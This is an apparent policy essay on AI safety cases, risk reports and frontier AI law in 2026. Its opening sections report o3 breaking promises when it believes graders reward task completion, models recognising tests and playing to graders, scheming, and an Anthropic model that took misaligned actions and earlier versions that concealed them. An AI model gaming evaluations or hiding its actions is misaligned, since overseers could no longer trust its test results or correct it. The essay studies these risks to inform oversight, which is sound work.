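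| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The researchers found a similar upward trend across 14 coding evaluations, using trivial preferences such as the style of quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied. These results come from a model without safety training and do not measure how often any released OpenAI product is dishonest.

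The consequences for a safety case follow from a standard rule of probability:

odds of reward-seeking after a pass = odds before × (chance that a reward-seeker passes ÷ chance that an aligned model passes)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a reward-seeker. An aligned model would pass an honesty test 99% of the time, and a reward-seeker would pass 95% of the time because it can tell what the test rewards. If the model passes, the assessor should still think there is about a 19% chance that it is a reward-seeker. Running a thousand similar tests would add little evidence if a reward-seeker that passes one would probably pass them all.

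Frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which the program at Sizewell B could not do when given a simulated pipe break. Højmark and colleagues describe cases in which a model recognised the kind of test they use and chose the users' preference because it expected the graders to reward that. Partly to avoid this problem, they changed the models' beliefs through training rather than written instructions.

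Reading the model's written reasoning helps only some of the time. In one set of tests, the two versions of o3 mentioned their grader in about 30% of transcripts but acted to please it in about 40%. The experiment gives developers better evidence, because an aligned model should behave much the same whatever it believes about the grader. But the experiment has covered only a few behaviours so far, and reward-seeking is only one way a model's aims could be wrong.

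### What Anthropic has argued

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that resemble safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for future obligations. They concluded that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. No decision depended on the argument yet, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such an argument.

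In early 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covered the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The company argued that its experience with earlier models gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals in this one, and that its tests had found no dangerous, coherent goals. It also argued that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The argument about the model's goals therefore still depended partly on a weakness that better models would not have.

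In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm, because it did not believe that the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

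Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, which include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
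- If a model is misaligned, the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered the right threats.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that its current models are unlikely to have undetected misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says some of this evidence makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they do not share a flaw. If models often recognise when they are being tested, both the current models' test results and the earlier models' good record could be misleading.

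Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that their covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. These limitations affect the report's central claims, so its conclusion is a judgement that new evidence could overturn.

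Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the security commentary, it also kept the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes several problems in the company's own work, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. It also discusses how far Anthropic had exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of the model's aims.

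### Who could check the argument

Outsiders have reviewed these reports from the beginning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other material. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that the process would not withstand a developer who tried to game it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but called for more analysis in some places.

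Some reviewers have had more freedom than others. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A dispute about automated research shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

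In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

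METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's investigation, concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

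Readers cannot settle the question for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, which is more than outsiders can learn about most of Waymo's or Aurora's evidence. But a second reviewer could not repeat METR's work from the public version.

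In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Such access is a substantial improvement on reading a finished document. However, METR cannot stop a release, whereas the regulator at Sizewell B could refuse to let the owner load fuel.

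### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that AI researchers have justified safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, but have left out much of what made them useful there. Researchers at York also developed the AMLAS method used for SMIRK.

Critics mainly object that most of the AI work considers safety too late, by asking whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Aerospace engineers have reasons to trust an engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many steps. An AI developer could similarly record why it removed certain material from the training data, or what it considered before adopting a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

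Feakins and colleagues also think the analysis of hazards is thin. Clymer and colleagues consider harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. An engineer would normally list the hazard first and then estimate how likely and severe its effects are.

Some of their criticisms concern how the argument is constructed. Goemans and colleagues place three kinds of evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, without an argument for why monitoring and emergency plans would be enough. Feakins and colleagues worry that such work could lead to "paper safety", in which a document is used merely to approve what a company has already decided to do.

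They do credit AI researchers with testing models rigorously and publishing a great deal about the models' risks, which could contribute to a proper hazard log. Their own example follows two hazards, models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that deceive, through development, deployment and later use.

Goemans and colleagues have a partial answer. They deliberately limited their template to deployment, said that decisions about training matter too, and presented it as one piece of a full safety case. Anthropic's August report goes further than the early papers, since it examines how the company trained its models and covers one that it used only internally. But the report describes models that already existed, so it came too late to change decisions made months earlier.

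Earlier and better engineering would not remove every difficulty. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as an ordinary reduction of risk. A machine guard that cuts injuries by that much does make a factory safer, but a model that schemes less in tests might instead have learned which behaviour its testers punish. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that such training carries over less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders.

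Feakins and colleagues suggest the ALARP test for weighing extreme risks, but they observe that the severity of a human extinction risk appears to be infinite. If it is, no precaution would ever be grossly disproportionate, however small the chance of disaster, so a developer could not use the test to decide when to stop adding precautions.

### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce a convincing safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts in almost every field. Greenblatt's example is a case showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. If companies build such AI within four years, Greenblatt gives them less than a 20% chance of successfully making that case.

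Part of the difficulty is security, because a company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments. The other part is scheming, because even if all the evidence looked favourable, Greenblatt might still put the chance that a model was scheming at around 3%. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, other precautions would have to prevent a catastrophe in about 11 of every 12 cases of scheming, and someone would have to show that they could.

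Greenblatt also expects companies would carry on without a convincing safety case. A pause long enough to write one could last for years and ruin a company's ability to compete. Greenblatt does not think a relatively responsible company should always pause alone, since it might do more good by using its models to reduce the dangers from other companies.

Another worry is that writing a safety case could bias researchers. Greenblatt warns that it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence about whether it is. Leveson made much the same complaint about confirmation bias in older industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases that merely confirm a decision.

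This reply is fair to the method, but the incentive remains because the company that writes the document still wants to release the model. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, which may help a little, because an author who has to state how much risk remains can report bad news without failing at the task. Anthropic did raise its rating for misalignment in August.

Greenblatt's forecast also does not justify asking for less evidence. If a company cannot show that its model is safe, that failure is useful information for anyone with the power to delay the model. But the forecast does mean that a safety case will protect the public very little if nobody has that power.

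### What better practice could fix

Developers could correct many of the faults in current safety cases with existing methods. They could start the argument before training, keep a full list of hazards, explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, and let reviewers see the material before a decision. Reviewers have already improved the arguments in this way. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could automate all research. By July, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for that kind of acceleration.

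Other gaps come from the limits of the science. Nobody has a reliable way to establish that a capable model has no harmful aims, or to show that a list of threats is complete. Widespread use provides experience quickly, as it does for robotaxis, but millions of harmless conversations reveal little about a rare situation in which a model could do great damage. That experience also goes out of date quickly. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that its time horizon was more than twice as long.

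For these questions, a more thorough safety case would mainly describe the uncertainty better. If a developer states that its evidence depends on models not recognising tests, researchers can see what to work on next, but the developer still can't justify a confident claim of safety in the meantime.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The early arguments have produced few lasting rules. The cyber template was meant to be reusable, and its questions about risk models, proxy tasks and testing effort still apply to any evaluation. But its conclusion holds only for models that fail the exercises, so an inability argument may not hold for the next model. The pump makers whom Wassyng and colleagues advised, by contrast, could expect a template to remain useful for several products.

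Anthropic's successive reports share a format of numbered claims, listed limitations and outside review. But the company changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports. Some revision is sensible when tests stop working. However, British nuclear and offshore operators have to persuade a regulator, whereas Anthropic sets its own thresholds, writes the argument that it has not crossed them and decides what to do if reviewers disagree.

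## Laws and proposals for frontier AI: arguments or rules

Anthropic was free to change its thresholds in 2026 because no law fixed them. California and the European Union had frontier AI laws in force by then, but both let developers propose how much risk to accept. The EU expects a developer to justify that choice for each model, while California mainly requires it to publish its plans and follow them.

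### What the law requires in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

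The act does not set the thresholds or safeguards, so a company can comply by promising only a weak test and running it. If it promises to test every model's hacking skills and then skips a test, it has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 is not fully goal-based regulation, because it does not require developers to achieve a stated safety result.

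A document can satisfy such requirements without reducing risks enough. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for developers, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53, but said it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels.

SB 53's defenders see it as a way to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma the law is meant to ease: early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and gives public bodies some means to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

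Politics also explains why the requirements are mild. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Its report, *Toward a Federal Framework*, lists a safety framework first among four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a goal. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but does not specify how far they must reduce those risks. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies can comply by following the code or by showing the European Commission that they have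 "alternative adequate means of compliance". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. The company then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is in effect a safety case, though it isn't called one, and those conditions resemble the "defeaters" in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. But the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

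The table sorts the main requirements by type.

| Type of requirement | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The developer publishes it and must follow it | The developer sends it to the AI Office and must follow it |
| Safety argument | A summary of risk assessments, with no duty to show that the overall risk is acceptable | A justification for each model that its risks are acceptable |
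| Fixed measures | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both regimes are most prescriptive about reporting incidents, which is reasonable because a regulator can set a deadline without understanding how a model works. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore reject a company's justification after release, which California cannot do under SB 53.

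### A justified case before release

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes licensing the most advanced general-purpose systems, "with the burden of proving the system's suitability for release resting on the developer". The British regulator put the same burden on the owner of Sizewell B.

Requiring a safety argument is attractive because the regulator does not have to predict every danger. If a developer builds a model that can do something nobody had thought to prohibit, the developer still has to explain why releasing it is safe. A list of rules would not cover the new ability until someone updated the list.

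But a duty to prove safety is workable only if there are adequate methods for proving it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its most important requirements relied on things that do not exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. The Institute thought these would take years to build. A law that required a full safety case before release would need the same methods sooner.

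If Greenblatt is right that companies would probably fail to make a convincing safety case for AI that outperforms the best experts, a regulator that required one would usually have to refuse approval. The requirement could then amount to a ban of unknown length on the most powerful systems. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a paperwork requirement that a careful company could expect to meet.

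### Minimum rules now

Other campaigners want the government to write binding rules immediately. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Congress to let the government, instead of AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and federal rules that states could add to. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

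An unsigned American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, is more specific about the rules. Federal agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then check that each model had the safeguards for its level.

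The proposal copies two existing scales. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets four biosafety levels for laboratories. At level 4, which covers pathogens such as Ebola, staff wear air-supplied suits or handle the pathogens inside sealed cabinets.

An AI version might use levels like these invented ones. A model that gave novices no more help than a search engine would be at level 1 and need only ordinary security. A model that raised novices to the standard of a trained apprentice in hacking exercises would be at level 2, and its developer would have to screen conversations and restrict who could copy the model. A model that could run a whole attack by itself would be at level 3, and only vetted customers could use it.

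Such a scale would give developers and examiners definite criteria, and every company would face the same requirements. According to the framework, without a scale regulators have nothing to require and examiners have nothing to enforce. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic and its reviewers could disagree about whether the company had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had written itself.

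The difficulty is deciding which level a model belongs to. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and doctors have observed how Ebola spreads and kills, but a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried, whether the model performed as well as it could, and whether the tests were difficult enough. Models would also improve during the six months before the scale appeared. If their time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured for software tasks, they would be about three times longer by then (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). Levels defined by what a model can do would stay useful longer than a list of named tests, but the safeguards would need frequent revision.

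The nuclear example is also weaker support for replacing arguments with rules than it seems. Operators of the Department of Energy's more hazardous facilities must write a safety analysis that the department has to approve. The hazard category alone does not establish that a facility is safe. A hazard scale for AI could similarly be used to decide which models need a full safety case and how demanding it should be.

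### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles and moving towards rules. One example of a principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure, and one example of a rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but developers are less sure what they require and regulators have to spend more on enforcing them.

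Schuett and colleagues would begin with principles because they assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The regulator would closely monitor how companies apply the principles, urgently build its own expertise, and probably replace more of the principles with rules over time.

Most of this still fits the evidence in 2026. The assumption about developers needs a qualification, since the people who know a design best may also overlook its dangers. The plan needs close oversight, because a regulator who does not see how companies apply a principle cannot learn which rules to write. SB 53 gives developers the freedom Schuett and colleagues recommend, but much less supervision. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure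 the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government test advanced models first and use the results to design a permanent system of oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (October 2025). The government would then have evidence of its own, although the early results might come from models that companies had already replaced.

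Schuett and colleagues also point out that some requirements can be more specific than others. A lawmaker can set a deadline for incident reports because people already know how to report an incident. Deceptive models can be left to a principle, since people do not know how to prove that a model has no harmful aims. The choice between rules and arguments is therefore less stark than many campaigners suggest.

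### Whether safety cases should harden into standards

Clymer and colleagues also suggested turning safety cases for AI into hard standards over time. Feakins and colleagues object that this reflects a misunderstanding of what a safety case is for. They argue that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case changes with the system and its use. They see safety cases as part of a flexible, goal-setting approach and write that they "are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules".

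This is too strong as a description of other industries. British nuclear inspectors turned the special procedure used at Sizewell B into a standing principle, ESS.27, with two fixed headings and a limit on the reliability that anyone may claim for a single computer-based system. The American nuclear industry's Licensing Modernization Project standardized the steps for choosing which accidents to analyze and for classifying equipment. Developers in both countries still have to write an argument about their own plant, though parts of it are now standard.

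Aircraft software is better evidence for Feakins and colleagues' argument. DO-178B lists its requirements without giving the reasons for them, which makes it hard to judge whether a new method is a safe substitute.

The effect of turning a safety case into rules therefore depends on which part becomes a rule. ESS.27 fixed the questions a developer must answer and a limit on what the developer may conclude. Regulators could similarly require every AI developer to explain how it knows that a model was not underperforming in tests. That question will still matter when models are far more capable. A rule that a model is safe if it fails 100 specific hacking exercises would be much riskier. It might have looked sensible in 2024, but companies can train models on such exercises, and a later model might pass them or be dangerous in a way they did not cover.

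An AI regulator would also have to revise its rules far more often than the nuclear inspectors did. About 14 years passed between the inspectors' 1992 principles and the edition that contained ESS.27, and the software they regulated changed slowly over that time. An AI regulator should publish the reason for each rule so that developers and reviewers can tell when it no longer applies.

### A goal that nobody has defined

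Goal-based regulation requires a stated goal, and in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had not set one for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British policy, beginning with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of evidence of safety before release, and of any power to halt deployment. Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety, so its developers have no detailed rules to follow and no legal goal to meet.

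The committee thought that the government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they can't use that expertise to work out how much of this risk the public should tolerate in exchange for better medicines. Companies have made this decision by default, even though most of the people exposed to the risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

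American lawmakers have defined the size of the harm but not an acceptable chance of it. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer estimates that its model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to such a disaster each year, the definition covers that risk but doesn't establish whether it is low enough. The radiation limit in Part 53, the new American reactor rule, drew the same complaint.

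The bill requires developers to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" and leaves private assessors to judge whether a developer's precautions achieve this. Without a common benchmark, one assessor might accept a one in 1,000 chance of harm while another might insist on one in a million.

A numerical target would not solve the whole problem. Goemans and colleagues had good reason to leave one out of their cyber template, since a developer required to meet a target that cannot be measured may produce a figure that meets it. Lawmakers could instead adopt a comparison, as Britain did with its "careful and competent" driver, or a test of effort such as ALARP. Neither transfers easily to frontier AI, because no human job provides a benchmark for a general-purpose model, and ALARP gives little guidance where the possible harm has no clear limit.

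With a hazard scale, the developer only has to match the safeguards to the level, but whoever writes the scale still has to decide how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. If level 2 requires conversation screening that misses one dangerous request in 100, the agencies have accepted the harm those misses might do, whether or not they say so.

Letting officials block models without stating a goal may be worse than requiring either safety arguments or compliance with fixed rules. In August 2026 ARI reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer cannot write a useful safety case under those conditions, because it does not know what it has to show. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or to keep out an unwelcome competitor.

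### A judge with access and independence

Someone also has to judge the argument. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and is widely respected, but the Commons committee stresses that it is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it may not see a model before release, and nothing is certain to happen if it disagrees with a company about safety.

In the United States, the evaluators with the best access are private organisations that the companies invite in. Anthropic compares the six members of the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It can redact parts of the team's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

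In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope can leave out a subject that later proves important, and a delay could mean that the public reads a warning about a model only after it has gone on sale.

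The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. Examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. They cannot make it act, but they can tell the public that something is wrong, which gives the company a good reason to listen.

METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare two leading developers' evidence and build the expertise that Maibaum and colleagues feared certifiers would lack. But a mistake in METR's methods could affect the assessment of both companies.

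Congress is considering a bill that would make these arrangements more formal. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to hire one to assess its framework and precautions continuously. Penalties under the bill's reporting provisions could reach $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says a congressional watchdog would report annually on whether the verifiers were still independent of the developers. This check is needed because a developer that hires its own verifier can reward a lenient one with repeat business.

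ARI proposes a different order, in which government examiners would do the work first and accredited private verifiers would take over some of it later. The government would gain direct experience before it had to decide which private firms were competent, but it would have to hire people whom AI companies are competing for. The field is small. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had moved to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

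Clymer and colleagues suggested another protection against one-sided arguments, a "risk case" that sets out why the system might be dangerous. Reviewers would read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history does not show that the idea would fail for AI. A risk case written by independent reviewers could correct for the developer's wish to release its model, but only if those reviewers had seen the same evidence as the developer.

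### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models. Suppose tests cannot show whether a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer would have to hold the model back if it had to prove that the model was safe, but could sell it if the government had to prove that it was dangerous.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a position between these. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, so developers would have to produce evidence only if asked. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe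 models and would override state AI laws.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, put more of the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

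Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a model that could teach someone to make a dangerous virus may pose a grave risk for years without anyone being able to show that an attack is about to happen. The government would also have to rely on evidence held mostly by the developer. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework under which developers would test their most capable models, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. Those duties would help officials build a case, but the government would still have to prove it.

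One argument for Anthropic's approach is that officials who can block a product without proving anything may act for political reasons. ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria suggests that this is a real risk. A court would make the government explain its decision. But lawmakers could provide the same protection by letting a developer appeal against a refusal, while still requiring the developer to show that its model is acceptably safe.

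Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is a prescriptive rule, and its main advantage is that it applies without anyone having to prove anything. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successor. However, 60 to 90 days may not be long enough, since it is roughly the gap between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the evaluators found a serious problem on the last day, the outcome would depend on the blocking power and on who had to justify using it.

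The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must show | To whom | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | That it has published a framework and follows it | The public and state officials | Seek penalties |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Why each model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office | Fine the developer or restrict the model |
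| FRONTIER Act (bill) | That its precautions reach acceptable levels | A licensed verifier | Seek penalties |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | That it takes reasonable steps, if asked | The commerce secretary | Block an unsafe model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Less than the government, which must prove an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Block the model if it wins |
| Hazard-scale framework (proposal) | That its safeguards match the model's level | Federal examiners | Enforce the required safeguards |

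Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg* (2026), that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and the laws passed so far tend to resemble what the leading companies already did.

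But the charge fits some proposals much better than others. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and a revenue threshold like California's can spare small firms. The leaked bill is easier to criticise on these grounds, because a developer gains most from a law that makes the government prove its case in court. The campaigners who wrote to the Senate in September shared Sacks's worry about companies writing their own rules, but they concluded that the government should write stricter ones.

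A power to stop a model is also useless once the developer has published it for anyone to download. The Commons committee therefore wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The case for making developers justify a release beforehand is strongest for these models, because a regulator can later lift a mistaken delay but can't undo a mistaken approval.

None of the American federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress opens in January 2027. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly.
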